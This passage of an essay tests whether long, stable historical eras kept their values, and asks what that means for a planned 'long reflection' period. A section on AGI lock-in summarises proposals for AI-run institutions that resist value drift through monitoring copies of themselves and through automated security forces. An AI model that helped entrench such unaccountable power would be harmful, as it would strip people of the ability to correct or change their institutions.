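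Yu's work makes this a better example of moral reflection than the Chinese emperor Yongzheng's emancipation of outcast groups, because Yu had made the moral case and a king had read it. But the state also wanted more free commoners, who paid taxes that slaves did not. Slaves had been running away in large numbers, and landowners found tenants and hired hands cheaper. Japanese troops were occupying the capital when the council met in 1894. Most historians would probably say Joseon Korea kept its central values, since rank and obedience within the family still ordered society in the 1880s. They might answer differently if they compared the 1880s with 1392 instead of 1650.

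The Roman Principate ran from 27 BC, when Augustus became the first emperor, to the civil wars of the third century AD. People in the interior of the empire rarely saw an invading army. Rome had no official philosophy, and in 176 the emperor Marcus Aurelius paid for teachers of four rival schools in Athens. Emperors sometimes expelled philosophers from Rome or punished Christians, but nobody examined officials on their doctrine.

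Stoic philosophers taught that slaves and masters have the same capacity for reason. Seneca, one of the richest men in Rome, urged a friend to dine with his slaves, and the philosopher Epictetus had been a slave himself. Laws became a little milder. Claudius freed slaves whose owners had abandoned them during illness, and Hadrian took away owners' right to kill their slaves. Yet no surviving work of the period calls for an end to slavery.

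Neither turmoil nor peace seems to have made much difference to Rome's commitment to slavery. Rome looks like good evidence for the third premise because it kept slavery through the calm that began under Augustus, even without an orthodoxy. But Romans had been just as committed to slavery in the century before, when the republic was fighting civil wars and Spartacus led tens of thousands of slaves in revolt.

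The rich democracies of western Europe, North America, Japan and Australasia have not fought one another since 1945, and their values have changed a great deal. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between black and white people rose from 4 per cent in 1958 to 94 per cent in 2021. Eighty years is short compared with the other eras, so nobody can say whether the change will last, but these societies changed more in two or three generations than Tokugawa Japan did in ten.

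The four eras therefore match the illustration. Three mostly kept their values, and the one that did not was also the only one in which most people were rich.

### Security as a cause of change

Ronald Inglehart, the American political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, thought the rich democracies changed because their people were confident that they would survive and have enough to live on. He called this confidence "existential security", but "material security" is clearer because Ord uses Inglehart's term for something different. *Cultural Evolution* (2018) sets out Inglehart's theory.

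Inglehart started from the idea that survival dominates people's lives when they cannot count on it. After the Second World War, rapid growth, welfare states and peace between major powers let a generation in the rich countries grow up taking survival for granted. These people cared more than their parents had about free choice, gender equality, the environment and tolerance of gay people. People mostly form such values when young, so a society changes slowly, as younger generations replace older ones. Inglehart linked the shift to the wave of new democracies around 1990 and to the legalisation of same-sex marriage. He thought insecurity has the opposite effect. In a talk, Inglehart (2017) described an "Authoritarian Reflex" in which frightened people unite behind strong leaders and reject outsiders. He noted that since 1975 almost all the gains from growth in high-income countries had gone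 to those at the top.

The cross-country pattern he relied on is robust. *Cultural Evolution* reports that secure societies consistently rank high on individualism, autonomy and self-expression, and less secure ones rank low. Survey maps described in the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* also place more developed societies higher on secular and self-expression values. But a ranking of countries cannot show whether security or these values came first, and the rich democracies also had free elections, universal schooling and fast growth, which could also explain their values.

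In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reach a similar view from evolutionary theory. They begin with water fleas. Some species grow spines and helmets only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour takes energy to grow and slows the flea down, so growing it only when needed works better than always having it.

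Buchanan and Powell hypothesise that hostility to outsiders is a similar response, which people develop when they detect signs of danger from other groups, such as raids, disease or competition for scarce food. Hostility also has drawbacks, because a group that trusts no strangers loses trade, allies and marriage partners. Where people see few signs of threat, they can more safely extend moral concern further. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality "a luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. They compare the mechanism to a dial, since people can be more inclusive in some ways than in others.

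They claim only that low threat is necessary for inclusive morality, not sufficient. Favouring one's own group seems more basic to human nature than hating others, so people who feel safe may trade peacefully with foreigners without caring much about them. Rome and Tokugawa Japan are therefore consistent with the theory, but it cannot explain why these eras did not become more inclusive.

Threat does help to explain some events within these eras. Buchanan and Powell argue that people lose inclusive values when threats return, or when enough people merely believe that threats exist. Leaders who benefit from spreading that belief can exploit ordinary errors, such as blaming a whole group for one member's violence. The resulting hostility then provokes the other group into becoming a real threat. In Nazi Germany, a teachers' manual told schools to teach the Golden Rule but to make clear that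 it applied only to "racial comrades".

Tokugawa officials kept the fear of Christian conquest alive by making people tread on holy images for two centuries after the last Christian revolt. The literate officials R. I. Moore describes in medieval Europe likewise kept fear alive by defining new classes of enemy. Both groups were in little danger from the people they persecuted. Rulers can keep people afraid even in a secure era, and the long calm then does nothing to widen their concern for others.

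If Inglehart, Buchanan and Powell are broadly right, security tends to loosen inherited values, and the third premise gets the direction of the effect wrong. Poverty might then explain the entrenchment in these historical eras better than calm does. Peace did not make Japanese villagers secure when a bad harvest could kill a third of them. But poverty is a weaker explanation for the people who did the reflecting. Most Chinese officials and Osaka merchant-scholars, and certainly Seneca, could count on eating. If material security were enough, these groups should have moved beyond their societies' inherited values more often than they did.

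### What the surveys show

Surveys allow a more direct test, because many countries have become much richer since the World Values Survey began in 1981. If security changes values in the same direction everywhere, poorer countries that become secure should develop values more like those of rich countries.

Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, reviews the evidence that countries' values have not converged. His main example is a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who compared answers to 40 questions about values in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. The spread of national averages for each question grew by 28 per cent across all the questions, and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. It grew most on tolerance of homosexuality and other questions about individual freedom, and most of the growth came before the last few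 rounds of the survey.

Values in some countries changed in opposite directions. The share of Australians who thought obedience was an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 per cent. In other countries, values changed in the same direction but at different speeds. Between 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality on a scale from 0 to 1 rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, although average income roughly doubled in both places.

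The survey has added countries over the years, and unusual new members could make values falsely appear to diverge. Jackson and Medvedev found the same pattern among only the countries that had taken part throughout. An earlier study, *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared 18 countries in the late 1990s and the early 2010s and found a general shift towards the traits of rich Western societies. The qualities parents want in their children converged, but traits and countries changed at different speeds. With 18 countries and only two dates, the study is a weaker test than the larger one, though it shows that the answer depends on which questions and countries a researcher includes.

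Talhelm adds data from China, where income per person rose from about 100 to 10,000 US dollars between 1982 and 2020. Historically, rice farmers had to share irrigation and labour more than wheat farmers did, and people in rice regions are still more collectivist. He measured collectivism from census records of divorce, living alone and three generations sharing a home. The correlation between collectivism and rice farming rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020, even though the rice provinces' economies grew slightly faster. China has only about thirty provinces, so the difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

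He suggests that modernisation sometimes gives people resources that they use to live by values they already hold. On that view, material security does cause change, but the change can take people further along their own tradition. Qing families who could afford to support a chaste widow behaved in much this way. Inglehart had allowed for part of this, since he expected countries to move in the same general direction along parallel paths, each shaped by its own history, without becoming alike. Diverging paths are harder for him to explain.

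*Cultural Churn*, a preprint, measures how much a country's values change overall, which none of these comparisons does. It treats one country at two dates as if it were two countries and calculates the cultural distance between them. It covers 71 countries from 1989 to 2022. In some, the change over a few years was as large as the difference between separate nations, while others hardly changed. Countries that were developing quickly tended to change more. So did countries with strict social norms, which is surprising if strictness is supposed to keep values from changing.

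*Supporting Information for Cultural Churn* reports that a rise in a country's human development index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, had one of the strongest links with change in values. Countries that started at a high level of development tended to change less, though this result depends on which data are used. For starting income, 87 per cent of the statistical models showed an appreciable effect, but only 33 per cent did after the researchers left out the earliest interval.

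The earliest interval covers much of the 1990s, and ten countries have scores only for that interval. Six of them, including Latvia, Hungary and Slovakia, were leaving communism, and their scores run from 0.045 to 0.081. The other four, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and the United Kingdom, score between 0.011 and 0.027. This suggests that political upheaval changes values, or at least what people will tell an interviewer. Kuran's account of hidden opinions makes the second possibility serious, because many people in eastern Europe could speak freely for the first time.

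These figures cover decades, not centuries, and they do not show whether values improved. They do suggest a way to reconcile Inglehart with the stable eras. Values may respond more to changes in how people live than to how secure people already are. A society could then enjoy peace and even comfort for a very long time while its values changed little, because its children grew up in much the same conditions as their grandparents.

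### Three other explanations of the modern change

Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay on moral convergence gives three explanations for the spread of liberal values that do not depend on people having reasoned their way to them.

They first suggest that the spread was a single wave that could have carried different values. They think modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. West Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing that war, which supports this explanation. On this account, the calm decades after 1945 preserved and spread the winners' values, much as the Ming and Qing preserved the curriculum they inherited from the Yuan.

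Another possibility is that liberal values suit post-industrial economies, perhaps because societies that hold them grow richer. The link between development and changing values fits this explanation, but it fits Inglehart's theory equally well. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the trend might stop if economic change left human labour with no value.

Their last explanation is that countries conform to one another because it helps them trade and avoid war. Britain, for example, pressed many other countries to abolish the slave trade. But between 1981 and 2022, trade grew enormously while national values moved apart on the questions that divide liberals from traditionalists. Conformity alone therefore cannot explain much of the recent change.

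If any of the three is right, the rich democracies are poor evidence that security improves a society's values, but they are still evidence against the claim that security keeps those values from changing.

### Rivalry between states

Some economic historians think competition drives intellectual change and unity stifles it. Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), asks why sustained technological progress began in Europe and not in China. After 1500 Europe was divided among many rulers, but its scholars wrote to one another across borders, in a network they called the Republic of Letters. A European thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory and keep the same readers, whereas a Chinese scholar who had offended the emperor had nowhere comparable to go. Descartes worked in the Dutch Republic, Hobbes fled to Paris, and Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration*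 in exile in Holland. Rulers who wanted talented people had a reason to welcome such thinkers, and those who wanted to suppress an idea could rarely coordinate.

Walter Scheidel, a historian of Rome, traces the difference further back in *Escape from Rome* (2019). After the western empire fell, nobody again ruled most of Europe, whereas successive dynasties reunited China. He argues that competition among states, and among the kings, nobles, churches and cities within them, made modern growth possible. Rulers had to bargain with the people who paid for their wars, and a ruler who blocked a useful innovation risked losing to a neighbour who adopted it.

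The stable eras offer some support for Mokyr and Scheidel's argument. China's Hundred Schools of Thought flourished when rival courts competed for advisers, and the masters could leave Paris in 1229 because another city wanted them. If Mokyr and Scheidel are right, the third premise is close to the truth, since a single peaceful order leaves dissenters without a refuge and rulers without a reason to listen to them.

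But both historians were explaining knowledge and wealth, and the competing states' moral record is much worse than their record on either. Between about 1500 and 1870 these states shipped some twelve million Africans across the Atlantic as slaves, and their rivalry for colonies made the trade larger. Witch trials were especially intense in the politically divided German lands. Locke, the exile who defended toleration, had invested in a company that traded in slaves. Rivalry protected people who had new ideas, including humane ones, but it also rewarded any state that profited from cruelty.

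Refuge is also possible without war, as it was for teachers in Japan's domains. There it produced the variety of doctrine one would expect from Mokyr's theory, at least until 1790. But hardly anybody used the freedom to question hereditary rank. The scholars lacked a reason to take up the question, or people around them who insisted on it.

### What else the eras had in common

Persecution is the most obvious alternative explanation to stability. It fits Ming and Qing China, where emperors killed authors, and the Latin Church after 1200. It fits Japan less well, because for most of the period the shogunate had no official creed and scholars contradicted one another in print. It fits Rome worst, because a philosopher risked more by insulting the emperor than by expressing any opinion about slaves. In the modern survey data, changes in a country's political freedom were almost unrelated to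 how fast its values changed. That finding covers only recent decades, but it also suggests that removing punishment is not enough to change values.

Low literacy may also have caused the entrenchment, since few people could join a debate conducted in books. But by common estimates about 40 per cent of Japanese boys and 10 per cent of girls had some schooling by the 1860s, far more than in medieval Europe, yet it was Europe that revised its rules on marriage and lending. What people learned probably mattered more than whether they could read. According to the London School of Economics, Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna studied nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries and found that more educated people tend to hold values closer to those of the West. Russians with university degrees, for example, were much closer to Americans than less educated Russians were. Higher education did not bring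 people closer to the values of China, Russia or India. Schooling seems to spread the outlook of whoever designed it, and the Chinese examinations did this very well.

The remaining possible cause of the entrenchment is who did the reflecting. In all these eras except the rich democracies, almost everyone with the time and standing to argue was a man with a stake in the existing order. Most lived on official posts, Church incomes or hereditary stipends, and Korean and Roman writers commonly owned slaves. This explains which questions they reopened. They changed their minds about bamboo, forged chapters and the nature of money, where a new answer did them little harm or powerful people wanted one, but rarely about wives, servants or outcasts, whose obedience benefited them.

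Scholars could argue against their own class's interest, as Yu Hyŏngwŏn, Li Zhi and Andō Shōeki did. Such scholars found few allies because the people who would have agreed with them could not read the essays or attend the schools. In the rich democracies, women and minorities could vote, publish and strike, and Elizabeth Anderson thinks moral change needs this kind of pressure.

| Era | Safe from war | One authority over teaching | Most people materially secure | Harmed groups could organise | Central values |
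|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1313–1905 | For long stretches | Yes | No | No | Largely kept |
| Latin Church, 1050–1500 | No | Yes | No | No | Some revised, slavery and coercion kept |
| Tokugawa Japan | Yes | Partly, from 1790 | No | Rarely | Largely kept |
| Joseon Korea | Mostly | Yes | No | No | Remade by about 1650, then largely kept |
| Roman Principate | Yes, in the interior | No | No | No | Largely kept |
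| Rich democracies since 1945 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Changed greatly |

Safety from war does not distinguish the five eras that kept their values from the one that changed them. Japan, Rome and the rich democracies all had it, and the Latin Church kept slavery and coercion without it. A single authority over teaching distinguishes them only slightly better, because Rome and early Tokugawa Japan kept their values without one. The era that changed its values had both material security and freedom for harmed groups to organise, while the other five had neither. Six eras, some of them related, are not enough to show which of these two conditions mattered, or whether mass schooling or fast economic growth caused the change instead.

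*Culture, Institutions, and Social Equilibria* (2025), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, gives a reason to look at politics first. It treats a culture as a repertoire of attributes that people can combine in many ways, and the meaning of each attribute depends on the whole combination and on who holds power. In Chinese, English and African history, Acemoglu and Robinson find that people could form almost opposite combinations from the same materials, that these combinations often competed, and that political factors helped decide which prevailed. Confucianism could support Huang Zongxi's schools, where scholars would judge the emperor's policies, as well as the examinations the emperors preferred, which left those policies out.

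On this view, a society keeps its values as long as the political settlement that favours them lasts. The way the Asian eras ended fits this. Reformers in China, Korea and Japan dropped the examinations or the status order within a few years of deciding that the old government could not protect the country, although people had argued against both for generations.

It also leaves a narrower version of the third premise intact. "Stability" can mean that people are safe, or that the same kind of people stay in charge of teaching and law, and historians of China and Japan often use it for both. Chinese and Korean rulers kept their curriculum through invasions that killed huge numbers of people, so an orthodoxy can survive without safety. It does need people to keep enforcing it, and a long peace makes that easier by sparing rulers the kind of defeats that discredited their successors in the nineteenth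 century. Peace also gives a minority argument time to spread if nobody filters out the people who hold it, as in the invented kingdom without its examiners.

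## How far a planned reflection period would resemble these eras

The fourth premise of the argument from history is that a planned period of reflection would share the features that led earlier societies to keep their values. Safety from war is probably not one of those features, because societies kept their values both with and without it. More likely ones are an orthodoxy that rulers enforce, widespread poverty, and a learned class with little reason to listen to the people its rules harmed. The designers of a long reflection could try to avoid all of these, but they would find it much harder to avoid a powerful authority, the feature that most worries the proposal's critics.

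### What the designers could change

None of these societies set out to discover whether its values were wrong. Chinese examiners wanted loyal and literate officials, the Paris faculties trained clergy, and Matsudaira Sadanobu wanted competent retainers. Individual scholars did try to find out what was right, including Wang Yangming, who contemplated bamboo until he fell ill. But most of these scholars assumed that the sages or the scriptures had already given the answer, so they could only conclude that people had misunderstood it.

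A reflection period's stated purpose may have little effect unless people share it. Someone who simply wants to help the poor will keep doing so even after learning that something else matters more, but someone who wants to do whatever is best will switch to that. A long reflection needs many people who would switch. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people today don't generally act as if they were profoundly ignorant about morality or especially keen to learn more.

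Designers could also stop punishing dissent. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* quotes MacAskill's claim that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics". His example is Benjamin Lay, a Quaker from near Philadelphia. In 1738 Lay plunged a sword into a hollow book filled with red juice in front of a Quaker meeting, some of whose members owned slaves. The Quakers disowned him, but he went on protesting for another twenty years. In 1758 the Philadelphia Quakers decided to discipline members who traded in slaves.

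The philosopher Eric Schliesser complains, in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), that conscience is not high on MacAskill's list of concerns. MacAskill defends heretics for what they contribute to progress. Aquinas rejected that kind of argument, denying heretics any credit for good they did not intend. A right to follow one's conscience would protect heretics even if nobody found them useful.

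A planned period could include far more people than the schools of Kyoto or Paris did, especially if everyone could read and nobody feared hunger. It might still leave out those it harmed. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), imagines humanity reaching the period only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. He asks whether philosophers who owed their society to this would admit that those systems mattered. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people could design digital minds to enjoy their servitude and never complain. Kitcher's method, which starts from what people resent, would not detect that wrong.

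Finally, people in a planned period would know far more about other societies than Ming officials did, but they might have fewer living ones to observe. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, Robin Hanson contrasts the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of the 1700s with what he calls today's single world monoculture. John Courtney Murray's case for religious liberty owed a good deal to a country where people of different faiths already lived as equals, and records of extinct societies might have persuaded him, or his bishops, much less.

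### Hanson's objection

A planned reflection period would most resemble these eras in the power that somebody would need to hold. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, starts from the fact that many small choices are correlated. Suppose each family in a city buys a car because its neighbours have one. Forty years later the city has spread out, the trams have gone, and few people can walk to work. Nobody chose this outcome, and reversing it would mean rebuilding the city.

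Hanson argues that such changes are common, and that within a few decades they become too broad and deep to reverse without enormous sacrifice. An authority that wanted to prevent irreversible change for centuries would have to supervise a great many ordinary choices. That would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few localised dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thinks such an authority would deserve the name "world government".

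He then considers how living under this government would affect people's values. Generations who grew up in a static world of moral discussion would get used to it, and many would come to think it proper, even ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to do so, and the regime might continue forever.

The length of a reflection period can depend heavily on the voting rule for ending it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose all 200 countries must agree to end the period, they vote every ten years, and each is 99 per cent likely to vote for ending it. The chance of agreement at each vote is then about 13 per cent, and the period lasts about 75 years on average. If people grow fonder of the arrangement and each country's chance falls to 95 per cent, the average rises to about 285,000 years. Real countries would not vote independently,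 but under a unanimity rule a small drop in support for ending the period would still delay its end indefinitely.

Hanson's critics reply that the authority need only stop changes that are irreversible in principle. People could keep changing their cities and customs, as long as they stayed committed to seeking the truth and did not cross a few fixed lines. Some changes do seem to be irreversible in principle. Because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, a fast enough probe can eventually get beyond the reach of anyone who sets out after it. If the probe could copy itself, whoever launched it might control distant galaxies for good.

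"Irreversible" is hard to define. If a change is reversible whenever people could undo it, however difficult that would be, hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible, and the rule forbids almost nothing. If only practical reversals count, the authority has to supervise car ownership again.

Tokugawa Japan is a partial test of a narrow ban. The shogunate wanted to keep Christianity out and its subjects at home, but new ideas in medicine and mathematics flourished. To enforce the ban on one religion, however, officials had to monitor every household, and they came to suspect new doctrines in general. A ban on launching probes would be easier to enforce because rockets are harder to hide than private worship, but it would have to succeed every time.

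Another reply is that most of human history was extremely static by modern standards, so a stable world is less alien than Hanson implies. This makes the proposal more feasible but also strengthens his second worry, because people who adapt easily to stasis would be slow to end it.

Others defend the long reflection as better than the alternatives, such as a world that competition reshapes until it contains little that people now value. Hanson describes one such world in *The Age of Em*, where copies of human minds running on computers do nearly all the work. He sees a great deal to value in it, and he prefers even an unconstrained version of it to a reflection that never ends. Some of his critics have the opposite preference. This part of the dispute is about values, so evidence about how regimes behave will not resolve it.

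### Stocker's doubts

Stocker doubts that humanity could begin a reflection period without first settling the questions it is meant to discuss. Ending the danger of nuclear war, for example, might require a global government or one country with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people would have to set up one of these before reflecting on either. MacAskill has suggested that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence, but Stocker thinks whether to do so would be one of the main topics.

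Even if the period began, he expects somebody to break it. The first group to explore the galaxy might gain an enormous advantage, so each group has a reason to leave early, and a stronger one if it suspects the others will do so. Suppose ten groups each value a finished reflection at 150 and moving first at 100, and get nothing if another group moves first. A group should wait only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all nine others will wait too. If it thinks each of them is 95 per cent likely to wait, the chance that all nine do is 63 per cent, so it should leave. With six groups, the chance that the other five all wait is 77 per cent, so each should wait.

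Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could sustain the reflection period. He also thinks it would be too great a sacrifice for the people living through it. Ten thousand years is about five hundred generations, and most of them would be giving up gains for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids.

A much faster reflection would avoid some of these problems. Stocker cites an estimate that all human thought so far took about 10³⁶ computational operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. But he argues that building such a machine might take so long, and raise so many of the same questions, that it would become the long reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that an argument that would convince people after millions of years of thought may not convince them now. They suggest imagining how one would explain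 the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. If machines finished the reflection in a few days, most people would have to take its conclusions on trust, much as medieval villagers took doctrine from the clergy.

Calm may not even be good for philosophy. Thucydides hoped that his history of the war between Athens and Sparta would be a possession for all time, but, as Stocker observes, he could not have written it without living in that time and under its pressures. Huang Zongxi, who attacked the Chinese monarchy after watching his dynasty fall, fits this pattern, but Dai Zhen made his case against "principle" in the calm of the eighteenth century.

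Stocker also questions whether there is a single best society to discover. He agrees with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin that some good values are incompatible. Athens gave many citizens a say in politics and left them fairly free, while Sparta demanded military service and discipline from a few. No state could have fully combined the two. If Berlin was right, the debate has no natural end point. Stocker wonders why people who could carry on a shared philosophical project for ten thousand years would ever want to stop.

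### The morally exploratory world

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposes a "morally exploratory world", in which different societies try out different values and people compare the results. According to *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, he likens this to John Stuart Mill's case for free expression, where ideas compete and the best ones win. He wants free migration and free speech, and is open to charter cities, which are new settlements with their own laws. He also rejects halting growth, comparing civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff who will tire and fall if he stops but will be safe if he reaches the top.

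This version is much less static than the one Hanson attacks, and it partly addresses Larks's worry about stagnation. But MacAskill does not think diversity would survive on its own. A culture can spread by conquering its neighbours, attracting migrants or having more children, and none of these shows that its values are better. Without rules, he expects the ideologies that produce the strongest armies to suppress the rest. He therefore accepts what he calls the lock-in paradox, that people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a thorough lock-in of values. One possible rule would stop any country from becoming too populous.

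In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of the book, Hanson replies that MacAskill has mixed up two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over the world and forbid deviation, or competition between many societies could gradually favour the same values everywhere. MacAskill proposes rules to prevent the second. Hanson thinks any central power strong enough to enforce them could itself become the immortal ruler, and that values would converge much faster under it. He grants that more deliberation probably wouldn't hurt, but doubts it has changed values much in the past.

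MacAskill defends the locked-in rules by arguing that they would fix a procedure and leave the outcome open. In a 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he compares this to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which established a process of deliberation that left room for experiments. But the delegates also agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and they made that clause unamendable until then. Powerful people who help write a procedure can insist on exceptions that serve their interests.

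A neutral procedure can also be used later to enforce a particular doctrine. Examination by anonymous essay was fair by the standards of its time, and Chinese governments used it with several different curricula before the Ming settled on Zhu Xi's. The procedure did not depend on his commentaries, but rulers could require them because they controlled the examination rules. In a long reflection, whoever decided which contributions counted as serious argument might have similar power.

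### Reflection that cannot leave its starting beliefs

A planned reflection period could resemble these eras even if no ruler imposed a canon, because people might bring their own. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to let each person run billions of processes of reflection, each simulating what they would think after millions of years. But they suspect that many people today would find the idea senseless, assume that their views would not change, or see their wiser self as alien and undesirable. Such people might accept only a constrained reflection that could not depart from some favoured belief, such as a religion, environmentalism, or an overriding concern for biological humans. Politicians already do something like this when they choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into effect.

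Reflection constrained by a belief that people refuse to give up resembles the scholarship of all three eras, in which people refined a canon they could not discard. It could still correct many mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, and a person who insisted on their religion might let an adviser correct their mistakes about medicine or economics. An adviser might also find contradictions within their belief, as Gratian's students did in Church law.

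Commentary in these eras was loose enough that people could escape an orthodox belief by reinterpreting it, as the canonists did with the ban on usury. An AI adviser that checked every step of its reasoning against the starting belief would notice such reinterpretations and could refuse to make them. A planned period that relied on such advisers might therefore change much less than Ming China did, even if it produced far more commentary.

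### Institutions that do not drift

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think AI could also remove the causes that ended earlier regimes. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), they consider a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers used it to build an institution with fixed goals, the institution could pursue those goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and leave open how likely anyone is to do it.

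They first argue that an institution with AI could preserve whole minds that understood its founders' intentions and could answer questions about new cases. Modern readers of the Bible, by contrast, cannot ask its writers about a new technology, because the writers left only a text.

It could also protect them from copying errors. If each of five copies of a record has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong at a given point, and the institution goes by the majority, the chance of a mistake there falls to about one in 100,000.

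The institution would then have to prevent its own staff from changing their minds. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of an AI system that still held the original values, explain the situation to them in different ways, and let them vote. Other systems would watch for signs of doubt. At the extreme, the institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, including further philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about preventing changes in values than about preserving information, because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

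The remaining threats come from outside, like the foreign armies and warships that discredited the old order in China, Japan and Korea. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention a nonmilitary example from the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that other societies were richer and happier. A single worldwide regime would have no foreign armies or richer societies to contend with, and automated security forces would not join a coup against it.

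In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill adds that disruptive inventions would stop once people had made all the major ones. Better forecasting would also make rulers less likely to lose power by mistake. On this view, a long reflection might have no outside source of correction, and would depend on people inside it to change course.

Hanson is sceptical of such predictions. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values still change, and that software becomes less useful as everything around it changes, even though it never ages. The examination system fits his description, since it lasted for centuries while rulers changed what it tested. But those institutions employed people, who had their own ambitions and eventually died, whereas Finnveden and his colleagues describe institutions run by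 AI systems. Nobody has evidence about how such an institution changes over centuries.

Stability of this kind could also protect a reflection period. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution might resist every influence except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral argument. They also warn that lock-in can happen gradually. A group could make its society stable for a few decades, then for centuries, growing more certain of its values along the way, and nobody could point to the moment when change became impossible. If everyone took part, they add, this might look like a long reflection.

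*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026), proposes the opposite use of the technology, giving most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems whose own values change as they reflect. That would avoid a fixed canon, but people might not know whether a change in the systems' values came from insight or from a fault. Historians have a milder version of this problem with Peter of Auvergne, who changed his view on the eternity of the world after the bishop's condemnation.

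### Safeguards

MacAskill's recent work leaves the design of these institutions open. The main questions in the 2026 interview include how widely to share power, whether AIs and future generations should have some of it, and when and how people should make the major decisions. In his *Viatopia* essay for Forethought, he writes that a good intermediate society would be materially abundant, able to coordinate to avoid war, and committed to making people more able and motivated to examine their values. The historical cases are relevant to four safeguards that could limit whoever was in charge.

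Scholars benefited most from the division of power among several centres, because they could move when one ruler or city turned against them. But separate centres can also adopt the same orthodoxy without much force, as Japan's domain schools did after Sadanobu's edict. If Hanson is right about the world monoculture, two hundred countries would offer less variety than their number suggests.

Centres that differed would create other problems. Each would have Stocker's reason to leave early, and Europe's rival states competed for slave colonies as well as for scholars. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect long reflection to drive views apart. Two people who set off together in slightly different directions will be close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. The countries in the voting example would then find it harder every century to agree on an end. A single authority could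 keep the peace among centres with different values, roughly as the Tokugawa shogunate did, but in 1839 the shogunate used that authority to arrest critics of its foreign policy.

The fates of Li Zhi and Jan Hus are reason enough to protect dissent, but dissenters also need an audience with something to gain from their arguments. Dai Zhen lacked one, though nobody punished him for attacking the hierarchy. Designers would therefore have to protect the right of harmed people to meet, protest and refuse to cooperate, as well as the right of scholars to publish. Okayama's outcasts defeated an order about their clothing by marching together, though their leaders were imprisoned. Animals, and any digital minds designed to be content, would need somebody whose job was to argue for them, just as every medieval disputation required somebody to argue the unwelcome side.

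Being able to leave mostly helped people whose skills another ruler wanted. A slave in Florence or a tanner's child in Japan could not leave. A single Chinese family could not easily escape footbinding on its own, but families could by giving it up together. This supports letting whole groups found communities under new rules, as MacAskill's charter cities might allow. But people could still move only between societies within the reflection. Anyone who wanted to leave the reflection itself would have to go into space, which the reflection is meant to delay.

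None of the eras had a fixed end date, so they provide no direct evidence about the effect of setting one. The US Constitution's clause on the slave trade is a small test. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1 January 1808, the first day the clause allowed, although smuggling continued. Slavery itself had no such date and ended only after a civil war. MacAskill lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open.

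If the period had an end date, a veto would end it instead of prolonging it. If all 200 countries had to agree to an extension, the period would almost certainly end even with 95 per cent support for continuing. This rule would remove the danger of an endless regime that Hanson raises, but it would let one impatient country end the debate just as people were making progress. Under a two-thirds majority rule, a single country would be less able to end the period or prolong it. Whatever the rule, someone would have to be able to enforce it against an authority that wanted to stay in power.

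The reflection period could instead continue for as long as new arguments were still changing people's minds. The Chinese case counts strongly against this rule, because an effective orthodoxy stops people from changing their minds, or from admitting that they have. A survey of Chinese officials in 1500 would probably have found almost no change in their views on Zhu Xi's teachings, and under this rule the period would have ended with those teachings as its result.
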